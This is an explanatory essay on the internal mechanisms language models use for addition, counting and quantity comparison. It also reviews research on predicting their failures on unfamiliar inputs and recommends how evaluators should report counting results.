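When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them. The account of its internal method is incomplete, because tracing captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives that account some support from another model, reporting single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit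 of a sum and others that track its tens digit.

The two paths resemble the way people combine approximate and exact number. A person can see that 36 + 59 is a little under 100 and recall that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But a person's approximate sense of number starts from a set of items, while Claude's size path starts from numerals in its input. Unlike counting, the last-digit path doesn't give the whole number, so it can't distinguish 95 from 5.

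The size path must also be far more precise than human estimation, because the combination works only if the rough sum is off by less than five. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would have a standard deviation of about 14 for a sum of 95, so it would be within five only about 27% of the time. To be within five 98% of the time, it would need a standard deviation of about 2.

### Adding by rotation

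Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do use an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the hidden state for a number $a$ is close to a weighted combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each value of $T$, called a period, places the number on a circle, like a hand on a clock face with $T$ hours. The first term places it on a line. A circle and a line together make a helix. On each circle, a model can add two numbers by rotating from the first position by the amount of the second:

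| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The first three circles match every number that ends in 5. The circle with period 100 narrows these to numbers ending in 95, and the line separates 95 from 195. The short periods encode the last digit and the longer ones encode size, a split similar to Claude's.

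Earlier researchers found this method, known as the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained on modular addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a nearly perfect match between such waves and the inputs to neurons in another small network. The match in language models is less exact, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's hidden state with one meant to restore the original answer. The original number's hidden state raised that answer's score by 8.34, and its fitted helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with only 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

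A model might use circles, even though a line seems simpler, because a line can be too imprecise for exact addition. A line fits GPT-J's number states with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding along it gives the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. For numbers from 0 to 99, that $R^2$ corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 per number, or 2.2 for a sum of two. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, rounding the sum to the nearest whole number gives the right answer about 18% of the time. A circle can supply the last digit, which isn't enough to determine the sum by itself. But when the last digit is exact, the rough sum only has to be within five of the right answer, which happens about 97% of the time under the same assumptions.

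GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. It got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Among the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers ten apart have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle with the longest period and the line can distinguish them.

When GPT-J's answers are 10 too low, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the error to the step that converts the sum's helix into an answer. A person who forgets to carry makes the same error, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and GPT-J's errors were not significantly more common in those cases.

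Kantamneni and Tegmark identified layers where the helix for the sum appears, but they could not isolate the calculation that creates it. They also found weaker evidence for this helix in Llama3.1-8B, which was right 98% of the time, than in the two less accurate models. They think Llama probably uses modified or additional methods.

### Different descriptions of the same neurons

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 can be described as a digit rule, which fits the bag of heuristics, or as a wave that peaks every ten numbers, which fits the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. Some features in Claude support their view, such as one for numbers that start with 9, which isn't a simple wave.

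Some evidence from Llama supports a compact, shared mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in a single layer, grouped by period. Removing them cuts accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer leaves it at 86%. Almost all the neurons that matter for calculations with months, weekdays and hours belong to the same set. A model that had learned separate rules for each subject would be unlikely to use the same neurons for all of them.

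In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found similar sharing of neurons between arithmetic problems written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. When a Llama model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that the failures come from its activations.

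The evidence that the neurons are shared is convincing, but the repair is weaker evidence about how the model calculates. The copied activations came from late layers at the last token, in a run where the model was about to give the right answer, so they may have carried the finished answer into the other run. The experiment doesn't show that the shared neurons could have calculated the answer in that other run.

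### Comparing quantities with units

A task with only two main cues makes it easier to see what turns a calculation into a heuristic. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The correct answer depends on the sign of

$$(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2),$$

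where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numerals and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

All seven models became less accurate as this total approached zero. An estimator comparing two noisy lengths would also become less accurate, but its errors would be random. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tested which information best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table gives the $R^2$ for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. "Close" means the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

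| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral and unit differences, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Numeral and unit differences, exact | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact total | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The model's preferences in close comparisons are thus largely systematic. They depend on roughly how much larger one quantity's numeral is and how much larger the other's unit is. Treating numerals and units separately can give the correct rule, because the two exact differences add up to it. The method is a heuristic because the model seems to combine the differences too coarsely, which matters only when they nearly cancel out.

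The team also changed hidden states to alter the numeral difference and the unit difference. The models' answers followed these changes more reliably than changes to the quantities on a common scale. This supports the view that the models use two separate cues, but it is weaker evidence of coarseness, because the team calculated the expected answers by adding the two differences exactly.

Sasaki and colleagues note that exact calculation "may coexist" with heuristics in the same model. When a reasoning version of Qwen wrote out its working, it often converted the units correctly. In easy cases, it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was clearly larger.

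### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. A combination of heuristics can still be right on every input. For example, the two-path method always gives the right answer as long as the rough sum is off by less than five. Over the range where this holds, the method is an algorithm in the strict sense, even though neither path could find the sum alone.

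School addition also combines simple parts, but it repeats the same steps for every additional digit, while the two-path method depends on the rough sum staying accurate. If the error grows in proportion to the sum, a standard deviation of 2 at 95 becomes 20 at 950, and the method is right only about 20% of the time. Nobody has shown that Claude's error grows this way, but some such limit seems likely unless the model has further paths for larger numbers. Neurons that respond to particular ranges of results are similarly limited, because larger results need new neurons, but a neuron for the last digit can work for numbers of any size.

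A model's accuracy at addition can depend on the range of numbers tested. GPT-J solved 80.5% of additions in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used numbers up to 99, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used numbers up to 300. The prompts also differed, so larger numbers may not explain the whole drop. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the way the model represents numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a method that works for two-digit numbers may not work for three-digit ones.

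Finding individual neurons that follow simple rules can't settle whether the model as a whole uses an algorithm, because both a loose collection of rules and an exact method could contain such neurons. A better test is to swap the proposed parts between problems and predict the model's answer in advance. For example, researchers could combine the last-digit signal from 36 + 59 with the size signal from 21 + 40. The first indicates a number ending in 5 and the second a number near 61, so the two-path algorithm predicts 65. If the model reliably gave the predicted answers for many new pairs, the algorithm would describe it well over that range. If the predictions needed a long list of exceptions, "a bag of heuristics" would be more accurate.

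The existing interventions on Claude are only partial evidence, since only some of them changed the last digit as predicted. A full test would need many such exchanges, on problems the researchers hadn't used to find the signals, and with numbers large enough to show where the method stops working.

Researchers could apply the same test to counting. Some of Gemma 4 26B's wrong counts in Dai and Fan's tests were exactly ten too low, the same kind of error that GPT-J makes in addition. Like GPT-J, Gemma may find the last digit and the rough size of a count separately, but nobody has yet traced its counting errors to such a mechanism.

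## Predicting failure on inputs unlike those tested

### A perfect record up to 20

Suppose a model counts the a's in rows of 1 to 20, with 20 trials at each length, and gets all 400 right. Someone now wants to use it on rows of 200. If the model goes through the letters one at a time and occasionally slips, each trial tests it on every letter in the row. The record then covers 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 4,200 letters without a slip. The 95% upper bound on the slip rate $p$ is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

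$$(1-p)^{4200}=0.05,$$

which gives a rate of about 0.07% per letter. Even at that rate, the model would count 200 letters correctly about 87% of the time, since $(1-p)^{200}=0.05^{200/4200}\approx 0.87$.

A bounded counter with a limit of 50 would also get all 400 trials right, but it would fail on every row of 200. Two other mechanisms in the table are consistent with these results. One is the rule that halves the length of the row. The other stores the count as a share of attention, with fixed-size noise that gives its answers a standard deviation of 0.15 at 20 letters. This second mechanism would get all 400 trials right about 98% of the time.

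| Mechanism | 20 a's | 50 a's | 60 a's | 200 a's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter, 0.07% slips | 99% | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| Bounded counter, limit 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy share of attention | 99.9% | 43% | 31% | 3% |
| Half the length | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The forecast of 87% therefore depends on the assumption of independent slips as much as on the data. Ten times as many perfect trials at short lengths would raise the forecast to almost 99%, but the bounded counter would fit them just as well.

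The 400 trials may also be much weaker evidence than they seem. There is only one possible row of 12 a's, so if a model always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating the trial adds nothing. The record then covers only 210 separate letters, and the guaranteed accuracy at 200 falls from 87% to about 6%.

Testing at length 200 is far more efficient. If the model gets all 20 of 20 independent trials right at that length, its accuracy there is at least 86% with 95% confidence ($0.05^{1/20}$), whatever mechanism it uses. The 20 trials use 4,000 letters in total, slightly fewer than the original test.

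Tests of real models also give reason to doubt the optimistic forecast. Dai and Fan list the counting capacities of 27 models that also appear on another leaderboard. All 27 could count beyond 20, but only nine had a measured capacity above 200. Five of the 27 figures are lower bounds, so the true number of models above 200 may be slightly higher.

### Equal scores and different rules

Networks with the same design, training data and score can still follow different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, where they trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject rows of brackets. Every row in the training data either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())", or met neither condition. A network could therefore classify every training row correctly either by counting the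 two kinds of bracket and comparing the totals or by checking the nesting.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new rows of the same kind. The networks then classified 1,000 rows such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some networks accepted nearly all of these rows, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A small third group used only the first bracket.

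The networks in the third group judged by the first bracket only on unfamiliar rows. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary rows, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the rows that a network should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training, because other networks went through a similar stage before learning the counting rule. If they are right, a network can retain a heuristic that no ordinary test would reveal.

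*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports similar variation in language models. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On the standard test, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

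D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut improves the score on the training data, so every model trained on those data should have the same defect. When training is underspecified, the rule a model learns depends partly on chance, and two models can have different defects. The researchers found underspecification in systems for medical imaging, language and health records, as well as in simple examples.

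A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. Even if a retrained model gets the same score on rows of up to 20, the old evidence about rows of 200 may not hold for it.

### Consistency across similar questions

Accuracy can also vary between inputs that seem equally easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 families of simple questions, 12 of them about counting objects in pictures. Each family has four questions that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The researchers asked every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

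The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but met the stricter standard for only 86% of families on average. The gaps between models were also larger under the stricter standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% under the stricter standard, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

Here too, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors. If every try failed independently at a model's average rate, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass about 70% of families and Opus 5.5 about 23%. Both did much better because each model's errors tended to recur on particular questions.

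It is hard to tell in advance which questions a model will fail. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In most families where a model made any mistakes, it got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A tester who tries only one version of a question can easily miss the one the model gets wrong.

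Other models' mistakes are a better guide to where a model will fail. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. How hard people find a question is a much less useful guide. Models did slightly worse on questions that all four human testers had solved (89%) than on those that three had solved (93%). Counting objects was among the easiest kinds of question for people but among the hardest for models.

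Miscounting caused about 23% of the wrong answers. More than half of these errors were near misses, usually off by one. The rates would be lower on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed. But 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the selection doesn't simply reflect those models' weaknesses.

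### Predicting errors from internal variables

Researchers could in principle use a model's hidden states to predict an error before anyone knows the right answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the model's mechanism, then changed the inputs in ways that should not affect how the tasks are solved.

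| Task | Usual accuracy | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the name that appears only once | 98% | Names in Chinese: 83%; reworded question: 71% |
| Judge whether a price is within a range | 96% | Another currency sign: 91%; typing errors: 80% |
| Name a city's country | 90% | Another language: 86%; different examples: 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | New option labels: 60%; misleading extra option: 55% |
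| Follow an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | 97% | Longer passages: 96%; reworded request: 92% |

Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model still computes the variables that its usual mechanism needs. In the price task, for example, one variable is whether the price is above the lower limit. The method has four steps:

1. Use ordinary inputs to find the part of the hidden states that holds the variable.
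2. Run the model on the unfamiliar input and record that part.
3. Transplant it into several ordinary runs that the model got right.
4. Check whether each answer changes as the mechanism predicts.

With $k$ transplants, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_i=\hat y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer after transplant number $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the answer the mechanism predicts, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A high score means that the variable still works as usual, so the model's original answer is probably right.

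The team also tried *value probing*, which trains a linear classifier to read the variable and treats low confidence as a sign of error. This method was less reliable.

They compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers to predict correctness directly from hidden states. The table gives results for one change per task, using the best version of the confidence score and a probe at the last token of the prompt. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

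| Change | Model's confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Another currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Different examples for cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Reworded Harry Potter request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on ordinary inputs, and on ordinary exam questions it did slightly worse than the model's confidence. On ordinary price questions, the correctness probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency sign was changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and the simulation's only to 0.86. A method for predicting errors can therefore become less reliable when the input changes,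 just as the model it monitors can.

The difference grew as the inputs became harder. In the city task, Huang and colleagues varied the country in the examples, and the model's accuracy fell from 89% with Vietnam to 72% with Suriname. The confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

Counting was not among the five tasks. To apply the method to counting, researchers would need to know where the model stores its running total, or at least understand part of the mechanism. The tested version also assumes that the variable lies in a flat subspace, but some counts lie along a curve. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed them whether or not it went on to answer correctly. A count in an early layer might be just as uninformative, since probes can often read the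 right count when the model's answer is wrong.

The method could also miss systematic miscounting. In its basic form, it compares the transplanted variable with the model's own answer, so a model that stored 49 for a row of 50 and reliably reported 49 would probably pass. The method also needs the new input itself, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict the length at which counting will fail. A program can check the answer for a row of letters more easily, so the method would be more useful for crowded photographs, which take a person time to count.

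### A predictive sign that is not a cause

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues is a counterexample. Using only ordinary rows, they looked for attention heads that distinguished brackets violating the nesting rule from other brackets. Networks with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the new rows.

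The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. If these heads implemented the nesting rule, the networks should have followed it less often. Networks with one type of head did, but networks with the more common type followed the rule more often. The more common heads were a reliable sign of the nesting rule even though they interfered with it.

The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary rows by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on the new rows. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. If removing part of a network doesn't affect its performance on ordinary inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the part won't matter on other inputs.

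These findings are compatible because the predictions are different. Huang and colleagues predict whether individual answers from one model are right. Li and colleagues predict which rule a network has learned, based on a pattern across hundreds of similar networks. Training hundreds of full-size language models would be too expensive, so the pattern would have to come from smaller ones and might not hold for larger ones. Even models that make matching mistakes can work differently inside. For example, a repair for counting errors worked in one model and largely failed in another.

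The study of line breaks in Claude is more encouraging, because the researchers used what they knew about the counting heads' attention to find strings that disrupted those heads. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using interpretability to design targeted tests like this, but describes detecting failures of generalization as a significant challenge for current methods.

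### Counting capacity as a predictor

A simpler approach is to use one measured limit to predict another. Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with scores on 66 public benchmarks. The most interesting relation was with the task horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks a model can complete.

Better models tend to do better at everything, so the researchers controlled for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. After this adjustment, the correlation between counting capacity and METR task horizon among 24 models was still 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87. Two other benchmarks had correlated equally strongly with counting capacity before the adjustment, but their correlations fell to 0.07 and 0.30. The METR correlation also remained significant after correcting for the number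 of benchmarks examined.

A correlation of this size doesn't guarantee better forecasts, so the researchers tested this by predicting the horizons of each company's models from those of the other companies. The general index alone explained 81% of the variation, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when they resampled the models to measure the uncertainty, the estimated gain was 6 percentage points, with an interval from −24 to 30, so counting capacity might improve the forecast a lot or make it worse.

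Individual models can be far from the general trend. Claude Opus 4 could count the furthest and had a task horizon of 100 minutes, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a counting capacity of only 43 and a horizon of 224 minutes. In the Claude Opus line, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes over four releases while counting capacity stayed near 600.

Counting capacity is also a rough guide to performance on more closely related tasks. Dai and Fan gave 29 models six tasks on small grids of digits, from counting the cells containing a certain digit to applying a rule to the whole grid. On average, the size at which models failed grew in proportion to their counting capacity. But the prediction for a particular model and task was typically off by a factor of about 4.5. GPT-5.4 failed at around 6% of the predicted size, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't fail until about three times the predicted size. In 19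 of the 174 model-task pairs, the model failed even on the smallest version of the task. Dai and Fan suspect that an unfamiliar format caused these failures but have not tested this.

Results were similar for tracking objects that swap places. With reasoning off, the length at which models lost track correlated with counting capacity at 0.66, but most of this correlation came from differences between companies. Within companies, it was only 0.24.

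Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also can't yet explain why counting should predict the performance of agents that can write notes. For now, someone who wants to know whether a model can do a long task should test it on long tasks.

### What an evaluator should report

A counting score is more useful if the report lets readers judge how well it applies to untested inputs. Li and colleagues compare this to the tolerances engineers specify for an instrument so that users know where it may fail. For counting, the report needs to give the range of numbers tested, the variations tried, the rival mechanisms excluded, and the input at which each remaining mechanism should fail.

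A report of the tested range should include the accuracy at each length and the number of different inputs used to measure it. An average alone doesn't show whether accuracy drops suddenly at some length or the model makes mistakes at every length. Repeated tries on the same input should count toward a separate measure, such as the share of inputs the model gets right every time.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. *Stratified* tests compare accuracy between groups of inputs, such as rows with many or few b's. *Shifted* tests change the whole set, for example by using new symbols or separators, which can change a model's counting capacity severalfold. *Contrastive* tests change one input and check the effect on the answer. Adding an a should raise the count of a's by exactly one, and adding a b or reversing the row should leave it unchanged. They can reveal an inconsistency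 even when the tester doesn't know the right answer, which helps with real photographs and documents.

For the model that was right on every row of up to 20 a's, the list of rival mechanisms might look like this:

| Rival mechanism | Where it should fail | Status after the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like estimator | Most rows of 8 or more | Excluded |
| Lookup table | 21 a's | Not excluded |
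| Bounded counter | Just above its limit | Limit is at least 20 |
| Noisy share of attention | About half of rows near 50 | Not excluded |
| Half the length | 12 a's mixed with 4 b's | Not excluded |
| Number of spaces plus one | 12 a's with one space doubled | Not excluded |

A tester should choose inputs for which these mechanisms give different answers. For a row of 60 a's mixed with 20 b's, a working counter returns 60, a bounded counter with a limit of 50 returns 50, and the length rule returns 80. The lookup table has no entry for this input. A wrong answer is then a clue to which mechanism the model uses.

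To find an upper limit, the tester can keep doubling the row length, from 40 to 80 to 160 and so on. Testing several neighbouring lengths at each stage is best, because most models make an isolated mistake well below the limit. Once accuracy drops, a few more tests between the last success and the first failure will locate the limit.

If accuracy never drops, testers can conclude that any limit is above the longest length tested, but not that there is no limit. Evidence about the model's mechanism could justify a forecast for longer inputs, but only if the report states the assumption behind it. The forecast is more convincing if testers write down the expected failures before running the tests, because they then can't adjust their proposed mechanism to fit the results.

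### When only the deployment range matters

A model's user may object that its mechanism doesn't matter if it gives the right answers on their inputs. If a warehouse needs to count boxes on shelves that hold at most 20, a bounded counter with a limit of 50 is as good as one with no limit. A lookup table that covered every shelf would work equally well.

This objection is right when the user can sample the actual inputs and they won't change. A direct test then predicts failure better than any theory of the mechanism, just as 20 trials at length 200 are more informative than 400 short ones. The user still needs enough varied trials to detect the errors that matter, including rare ones. If one input in 1,000 has an unusual feature that makes the model fail, a random sample of 400 inputs has about a 67% chance of missing it.

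The inputs a model receives in deployment may also change without users noticing. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a different currency sign or a few typing errors lowered the accuracy of a model that otherwise did the task well. A warehouse might install deeper shelves, change the packaging or replace its cameras. A user who knows only the old accuracy cannot tell which of these changes requires a new test. If the user knows that the model relies on the gaps between boxes, closer packing is the obvious change to check.

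Failures may also appear when the model changes. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 lose count much earlier than Opus 4.6, although they score higher on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A test with rows of up to 100 letters would probably have shown little difference between these versions, so a user who relied on Opus 4.6 for rows of 300 would have had no warning.
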